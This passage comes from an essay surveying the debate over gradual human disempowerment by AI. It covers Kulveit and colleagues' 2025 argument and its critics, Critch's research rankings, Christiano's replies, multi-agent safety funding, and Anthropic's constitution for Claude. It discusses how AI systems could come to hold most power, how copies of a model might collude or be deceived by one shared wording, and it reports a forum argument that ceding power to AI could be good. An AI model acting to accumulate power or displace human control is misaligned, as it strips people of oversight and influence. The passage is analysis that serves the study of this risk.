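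The criticism identifies a real gap, since none of the six claims in the 2025 argument includes people organising against the process. It is less fair about feedback, because the neutral channels that Kulveit and colleagues describe could also help people. As Jedlička acknowledges, Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but they expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it.

Jedlička's examples show that people resist new technology, but not that they usually win. The machine-breakers lost, and the screenwriters won limits on the use of AI while the studios still needed their scripts. A studio that could make films without writers would have had little reason to settle. So the critique is most convincing about the years when employers and governments still need people, and less so after that.

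Some of Jedlička's mechanisms could also make disempowerment harder to reverse, such as the early decisions that lock a technology in and the loyalist bloc that defends it. He accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He doesn't estimate how likely any path is.

### What would make the loss permanent?

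The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), expected people to voluntarily give AI systems more and more power, even if each system were aligned with its user, and thought humans would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) argues that people could lose power permanently even if they were able to switch the systems off. Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit, four of the six co-authors of the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, mentored that project.

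An off switch can lose its value even if it still works. In an invented example, a country has 35,000 doctors whose careers last 35 years, so 1,000 retire each year. AI diagnoses better than they do, and the country stops training new ones. After 10 years, it still has 25,000 doctors and could switch the AI off with tolerable harm. After 30 years, it has 5,000, and switching the AI off would kill many patients. Those 5,000 will all retire within five years, so if training takes ten years, no experienced human doctor will be left when the first new ones graduate.

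Still, this loss isn't permanent. The country could let the AI teach a new generation of doctors and then switch it off, but somebody with authority would have to keep wanting this for ten years or more. A country that gave up a useful technology alone might also fall behind other countries and abandon the attempt. *The Intelligence Curse* draws on research by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that states can only keep forms of society that survive competition with other states. New methods of coordination might remove this obstacle, but Drago and Laine expect them to arrive only after AI has begun to replace labour.

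The same research includes a case that counts against permanence. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons and chariots could dominate the battlefield. Ironworking later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Ordinary people regained influence because a new technology made them useful. If AI eventually does every job better than people can, it is hard to see what could make them useful again, but people living under bronze-armed elites could not have foreseen iron's effects either.

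Whether the loss would be permanent depends more on whether the chance of reversal keeps falling than on how high it is in any one decade. If people had a 10 percent chance of regaining their influence in each decade, the loss would have a 35 percent chance of lasting a century, but almost no chance of lasting a thousand years (about 0.003 percent). If the chance started at 10 percent and halved every decade, the loss would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. An argument that disempowerment would be permanent therefore has to show that recovery becomes less likely each decade and that nothing interrupts this trend.

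Kulveit and colleagues give some reasons to expect such a trend, mainly in their third claim, about falling reliance on people, and their fifth, about influence between systems. But they raise the possibility of a permanent loss only in their last claim, and none of their earlier claims shows that recovery would become impossible. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 argument supports a loss lasting generations better than a permanent one.

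Humanity could permanently lose its influence even if the AI systems are not prepotent. Everyone alive, acting together, might be able to switch the systems off but never reach agreement on that scale.

### Did people have this control to begin with?

Another commenter thought that the 2025 argument never properly defines the control that people are supposed to lose. On an extreme definition, humanity has control if anything it unanimously chose would happen. The commenter pointed out that even in a liberal democracy, a majority of citizens cannot reliably make a particular company switch off a particular data centre, because laws and procedures protect the company, and even a much larger majority could not do it quickly. The commenter added that companies already break laws and a few people already hold most of the power, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

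One reply was that a very large majority could get its way if it cared enough, because legislators who wanted its votes would pass a law. When such a majority fails, it is usually because some people have more power than others, which is different from humans as a whole having none. In Bales's terms, many citizens may already suffer domination, but humanity has not yet suffered disenfranchisement.

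A defender of the argument accepted that gradual disempowerment continues an older trend, and suggested algorithmic trading and marketing as examples of technology that already turns money into influence. The defender thought Duvenaud would put more weight on the break that comes when people are no longer needed. If the trend merely continues, voters who lose a dispute today can try again next year with roughly the same means, but after such a break they would have much weaker means each time they tried.

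### Could a peaceful loss be good?

On a forum for effective altruists, who try to do good as efficiently as possible, one participant in a discussion of the 2025 paper argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. Duvenaud and Millidge use the decline of the English aristocracy as a warning, but the participant argued that most other people gained as the aristocrats lost relative power, and that individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse. AI systems with their own goals might likewise trade with people to the benefit of both. The participant added that if the systems are sentient, their interests count too, and people might let them pursue their own lives, as parents do with children.

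Others asked what people could sell. The participant answered that they could live on property, as many retired people do, and that the law would protect them. Every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people do not live in fear of it. A critic replied that chimpanzees could never have made a law that kept humans out of their forests. The comparison with individuals today also has a weakness, because the police officers and judges who protect a citizen want the same protection for themselves, while AI systems might have no such reason to keep laws that protect humans.

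Another critic asked whether AI systems would earn a higher return on capital than people, and so come to own nearly everything. Suppose people start with 99 percent of all wealth and earn 5 percent a year, while AI systems start with 1 percent and earn 10 percent, and both reinvest everything. The AI systems catch up after about 99 years, and after 200 years people own less than 1 percent, though human wealth has grown about 17,000-fold. On these assumptions, people would be disenfranchised, with almost no say in what the economy does. They could still be rich, and so not incapacitated, provided AI systems had not bid up the price of land and food beyond what people could afford.

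Whether that is bad depends partly on who gains. Bales suggests that if AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, their greater influence might be just once such a society existed, but it would not follow that people today should want to create one. Some philosophers go further and argue that even a future without humans would not be a catastrophe, for instance because wiser beings might replace them. Both views depend on the AI systems having lives that can go well or badly. The aristocracy's decline was good largely because millions of other people benefited from industrialisation, whereas nobody would gain what people had lost if power passed to automated companies that experience nothing.

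## Does the argument change what researchers should work on?

Researchers have to choose projects long before anyone can say whether people will lose their influence, or for how long. Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES largely to help AI researchers choose, and the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment ends with its own proposals. The two sets of priorities only partly overlap.

### How better alignment could do harm

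Critch and Krueger think it is necessary to solve single/single alignment, which involves one user and one AI system, but they also warn that success at it could make society less safe. The research helps scientists understand cases with more parties, but deploying the results could create new risks. If a breakthrough lets a company release assistants that each serve a different customer, the world immediately has many principals and many systems, which the developers have studied only one at a time.

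As the two hundred heating systems on Ana's street get more reliable at finding the cheapest hour, it becomes more certain that they will all switch on together. This makes a blackout more likely until somebody works out how to share the transformer's capacity.

Critch and Krueger list other possible side effects. Rival developers may release powerful systems sooner if they believe they can control them. People may lose skills by relying on assistants. Methods that work on weak systems may also create false confidence about strong ones. For example, switching off a faulty printer is easy, but switching off a system that runs a country's food distribution may be politically impossible. They conclude that people may need to understand many-party delegation very soon after they solve the simple case, because nobody can learn from a mistake that causes extinction. This is a reason to start the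 harder research early, but not to stop the easier research.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built a small simulation of this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. A user and a bystander each try to reach their own targets on a grid, and an assistant can move boxes that block the way. The assistant learns to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how strongly a person's actions affect what happens a few steps later. Someone with the key to a locked room, for example, has more empowerment than someone locked in without one. The assistant has no goal concerning the bystander.

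Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant and under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the environments, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's goal even with the same layouts, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. So part of the remedy may be a better goal for the single assistant, perhaps one that gives the bystander some weight.

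The simulated bystander never adapts, but a real person might complain or find another route. The experiment also concerns blocked paths rather than leverage, because the user never needed the bystander. It therefore supports the worry in ARCHES about side effects more than it supports the 2025 argument.

### Critch's ranking of research areas

In the 2020 post that contains the calculation about a million operations, Critch gave ten areas of AI research scores out of 10 for how much they help to prevent existential catastrophes, and called the scores entirely subjective.

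| Research area | Simplest case it applies to | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Many people, many systems | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning understandable) | One person, one system | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Many people, one system | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | Many people, one system | 6 | 3 | 2 |
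| Human-robot interaction | One person, one system | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | One person, one system | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (theory of how agents decide) | No people, one system | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several systems together) | No people, many systems | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (teaching machines what people want) | One person, one system | 1 | 1 | 0 |
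| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | No people, one system | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The three areas that involve several people average 7, and the four that involve one person and one system average 4.75. But interpretability, one of those four, ties for first place, so the number of parties explains only part of the ranking.

Critch mainly judged research by whether it helps the public and governments make demands on technology companies, for instance that AI should be fair or should not cause human extinction. A company can resist a demand by claiming that nobody knows how to meet it. This excuse is more convincing if the necessary methods are ten years away than if they are one year away, so publishing honest partial solutions makes a demand harder to dismiss.

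Critch saw fairness research as a response to an existing demand, and social choice research as preparation for a later one. If events move too fast for people to monitor, algorithms will have to hold other algorithms accountable, and someone must first work out how to combine the wishes of millions of people. Critch also rated interpretability highly, partly because institutions that rely heavily on AI could become too opaque to one another to cooperate.

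Preference learning scored low because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to sell products and advertisements. Critch also thought alignment research was generally unhelpful, because it would bring powerful systems to market sooner and leave less time for treaties. Events have partly supported this view. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, and the product's success after its release in late 2022 intensified commercial competition. But the same kind of training also taught the model to refuse many dangerous requests, so it is unclear from this case whether preference learning did more harm than good.

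The researcher Daniel Filan objected that demands for accountability are not reliably good. Established firms, for example, may capture their regulator and use its rules to keep out competitors. Critch defended the European Union's data protection law as a valuable start despite its flaws, but agreed that researchers should concentrate on legitimate demands.

The 2025 argument raises a harder problem for Critch's strategy. Companies and governments respond to public demands largely because they need the public. If that need shrinks, a company could admit that accountable AI is feasible and still ignore demands for it. On this view, the research that Critch favoured is most useful while voters, workers and customers can still pressure companies and governments to apply it.

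### Would institutional reform fit the problem better?

In the comments, Christiano questioned the ranking, starting with Critch's assumption that companies release a system once it is reliable enough. On that assumption, research on reliability brings the release forward without making the released product safer. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a company releases a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. Without new research, it might release one that scores 5 on each. If research raises reliability to 7, it could release one with a speed of 3, which is slower but safer.

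Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that one can treat it as the only factor. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in 2023 while it still sometimes turned hostile, which is evidence against that claim.

Christiano expected that once people solved single/single alignment, they would handle cases with many parties in two main ways. Firms and governments could use the same methods to make AI serve them as organisations, and individuals' AI systems could take part in existing markets and democracies. Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain, but proposed different work on them. People could reform the relevant institutions in anticipation of AI, which would mostly not look like AI research, and researchers could make AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society. Elsewhere in the exchange, Christiano mentioned AI that helps people negotiate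 and draft agreements.

Christiano considered institutional reform one of the most important things anyone could do, and work on useful AI abilities one of the most important kinds of research apart from alignment. But he thought computer scientists were probably not the best people to do either.

Sammy Martin, another commenter, defended Critch's approach as a neglected "plan B". He argued that studying how AI agents behave in social dilemmas might reveal an unexpected danger that a particular regulation could prevent, and that nobody can know beforehand whether the research will only repeat the ordinary lessons of good government. Christiano agreed, but still asked why Critch rated such work so far above alignment even before considering how few people did it.

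Christiano's proposals fit the 2025 argument better than Critch's ranking does. If a parliament stops listening to citizens because the state no longer needs their taxes, the remedy is probably to change constitutions, budgets and ownership. A better voting algorithm will not help unless the state has some reason to obey the result.

### The remedies in the 2025 paper

Kulveit and colleagues group their proposals into four kinds of work, most of which have some counterpart in earlier proposals.

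| Remedy | Examples | Nearest earlier proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Measure influence | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes; the complexity of laws | Critch and Krueger: track human abilities such as literacy |
| Limit AI influence | Compulsory human oversight; restrictions on AI ownership of assets; progressive taxes on AI revenue | Critch and Russell: regulate algorithms as governments regulate food and drugs |
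| Strengthen human influence | Faster and more representative democracy; AI that people can understand; AI delegates; forecasting and bargaining tools | Critch: interpretability and social choice; Christiano: both proposals |
| Align whole systems | A theory of how people can keep their values and influence in a society of humans and machines | Kosoy: social alignment |

The measurements are the newest part. Critch and Krueger wanted to know whether people were becoming less able, and ordinary statistics show whether they are becoming poorer, but neither would reveal that capable, prosperous people had stopped mattering to the institutions around them. The tax is also unusual because, besides giving money to households, it would subsidise human participation in key sectors, which could keep those sectors dependent on people for longer.

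Kulveit and colleagues have serious doubts about limiting AI's influence, and expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Limits usually mean giving up something valuable, and the more people give up, the harder they will try to get around the limits. A bank that could save $50 million a year by letting AI approve loans has a strong motive to employ one person to sign whatever the software proposes. Countries face the same temptation, because if some give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least say.

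*Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that giving people more power over institutions might not be enough, because a direct democracy might be more vulnerable to harmful cultural change. On aligning whole systems, it acknowledges that nobody has a compelling picture of how very capable AI could be part of society while people keep meaningful influence. A funder could pay for new statistics now, but would find it much harder to say what a theory of civilisation should achieve.

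### Work on gradual disempowerment since 2025

In May 2025, Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's six co-authors, published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*. The projects range from history to mathematics, and Douglas thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. Historians could study how power shifted in Meiji Japan or under the East India Company. Economists could stop treating property rights as fixed in their models and ask when such rights have failed.

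Some readers took the 2025 paper to be mainly about competition, and might therefore think that controlling competition would solve the problem. Douglas also wanted somebody to correct this misreading, and proposed asking which parts of the problem would remain under a single world government that could regulate competition. Its officials would still flatter their superiors, buy votes and form coalitions.

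Douglas most wanted to personally develop indicators of disempowerment. This project is difficult because governments are an obvious audience for the indicators but may have reasons to reduce citizens' influence. Douglas considered red tape against gradual disempowerment "basically doomed in the long term" but crucial in the short term, so the indicators would have to show which barriers are worth building. Douglas offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans submitted and received seven.

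Progress on measurement has been modest so far. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that even for military systems, researchers need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Such a framework might let them detect it early by tracking trends. Duvenaud has described a planned index of how much agency people are losing. Another project would train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, to test how well they forecast later events.

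*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formula for how much an AI adviser disempowers one person. Her disempowerment is the value of what she could have achieved without the adviser, minus the value of what she can now expect to achieve, both judged by the goals she had at the start. If a saver would have ended up with $100,000 alone and now expects $90,000, her disempowerment is $10,000.

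The index includes a credit for a benevolent adviser, so a person whose adviser treats her well could get a good score while becoming less able to manage without it. The formula also leaves out changes in the person's own goals, which are central to Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of everyday conversations with Claude, does consider people's values, but it describes gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem than the one it measures.

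Some work proposes new mechanisms. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that when AI systems allocate public resources to whatever attracts most attention, human deliberation starts to look like a harmful delay. In its account, institutions then delegate more, people lose the ability to challenge decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible. These steps are plausible, but each needs its own evidence, for instance that officials who delegate more decisions become worse at spotting bad ones.

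### Where the money is going

The better-funded research has followed ARCHES more closely than it has *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey with 44 authors including Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, appeared a month after that paper. It distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude.

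Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its principal is not enough, because even capable, aligned agents with very similar goals can produce disastrous results together. They recommend testing agents in groups, developing secure ways for them to interact, and borrowing from fields such as financial regulation. They also observe that many social processes work only because humans are limited in number and ability. A complaints office that expects a hundred letters a week, for example, might collapse if everyone had an agent to write them. They discuss loss of influence only briefly, citing the 2025 paper as one account of how failures might add up to a loss of control.

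In June 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners offered researchers up to $10 million for this kind of work, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). The partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder. The funders want realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents behave, secure systems for agents' identity and reputation, and ways to monitor large populations of agents.

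The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers projects up to $300,000 in a lower tier and up to $1 million in a higher one, over one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for 10 awards of $1 million or about 33 of $300,000. The call acknowledges ARCHES among the earlier work behind it. Applicants must explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem.

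None of the four priority areas concerns whether companies and governments will still need people. A study of AI's share of GDP would fit them poorly. The funders also exclude research that aims to promote particular policies or laws, which rules out much of the institutional reform Christiano had in mind. Other Cooperative AI Foundation activities in 2026 come closer to the 2025 paper's third remedy, including a workshop on AI for democracy and a post about letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

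80,000 Hours recommends that more people study gradual disempowerment, but calls its profile of the problem "exploratory". It names four organisations where someone might do relevant research, and suggests backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science as well as machine learning.

### Can an AI system refuse, as a soldier might?

AI developers can also try to build into their systems some of the leverage that people lose when those systems replace them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behaviour it wants its AI model to have. One passage addresses a danger that Kulveit and colleagues also raise in discussing the state, that AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers need. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power requires,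 and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

Claude should refuse to help with illegitimate uses of power, even if Anthropic asks. It should judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks, and whether people are acting openly. Anthropic also includes helping with the most extreme seizures of power among a few absolute prohibitions that no instruction can override.

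In the hypothetical country whose government no longer needs taxpayers, such a model ought to refuse to help when the government cancels the election, and its refusal would replace a check that citizens had lost. But it would not have refused any of the earlier, lawful steps. Anthropic accepts that people seek power and advantage in ordinary political and economic life, and Claude couldn't help anyone run a company or an election campaign otherwise. Gradual disempowerment consists largely of such ordinary steps, so the passage is a much better answer to AI-enabled coups than to the 2025 argument.

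Copies of a model also protect against coups differently from a crowd of officials. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officials, each with an independent 1 percent chance of ruining it by leaking the plan. The chance that nobody leaks is about 0.004 percent. If 1,000 copies of one model replace the officials and all behave alike, a 1 percent chance of refusal gives the plotters a 99 percent chance of success. The model has to be far more dependable than any single official to provide the same protection. Careful training might achieve this, but plotters who find a wording that deceives one copy can probably use it on all of them.

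The check also depends on who trains the model. A government could buy a more obedient one or train its own, and Anthropic says its constitution covers general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Officials may refuse because they and their families will live under the result, whereas Claude would refuse because of a document that one company wrote. Some of the leverage therefore passes from the public to that company. The passage is still worth having, since it could stop an urgent danger with little downside for ordinary users. But it gives citizens nothing they can withhold to press for better schools or fairer taxes.

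### Should single/single alignment still come first?

Greenblatt defended prioritising alignment in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, which he said took about an hour and a half. He thought all humans were more likely to lose power through technical misalignment than through losing their economic value. His argument again relied on loyal AI representatives, and he added that researchers could leave difficult subjects, such as aligning whole civilisations, to AI systems that were already aligned.

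Greenblatt's first choice was a rule requiring AI companies to let other firms adjust their models in depth, with safeguards against misuse such as bioweapons. Independent firms could then compete to offer versions that serve users more faithfully, without the AI companies having to publish their models. One critic doubted that this would produce better representatives, because companies already train their models to be helpful. Another thought that representatives would arrive too late. In this critic's view, the legal departments of large companies will use AI better than ordinary workers can until it is good enough to make its user's skill irrelevant, and by then the workers may have nothing left to bargain with.

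Greenblatt was also sceptical of Douglas's proposal, one of several, to develop AI that works with people instead of replacing them. Douglas hoped to lengthen the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone, and thought that much of the industry aims at fully independent agents because they are an easy target, not the best one. Greenblatt replied that improving AI's general abilities is probably the most effective way to make it more useful to people, but would also help it replace them. Companies already have large incentives to make AI more useful, so a few more researchers would change little.

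That reply does not apply to measurement, because companies have little reason to pay for it. Measurement is also more urgent than theory, because a statistician who starts in 2035 will struggle to work out how many company decisions people still made in 2026.

The case for moving some effort to gradual disempowerment depends on how many people already work on each problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that misaligned AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and has 1,000 researchers, while gradual disempowerment carries a 5 percent risk and has 20. Suppose also that each doubling of the researchers on a problem removes a tenth of its risk. Ten more people would then reduce the risk from misaligned AI by about 0.03 percentage points, or the risk from gradual disempowerment by about 0.29 points. They should therefore work on gradual disempowerment unless progress on it is about ten times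 harder. Critics who say that gradual disempowerment has no good solutions are in effect claiming that progress is that much harder, which is difficult to check because so little work has been done.

The two problems also compete for researchers less than the figures suggest, because they need different expertise. An economist who starts measuring AI's share of GDP probably gives up another economics project, not alignment research. An interpretability researcher who turns to constitutional law leaves work that few people can do for work that others are better trained to do. The 2025 argument therefore gives economists, historians and political scientists a much stronger reason to change their plans than it gives most alignment researchers.
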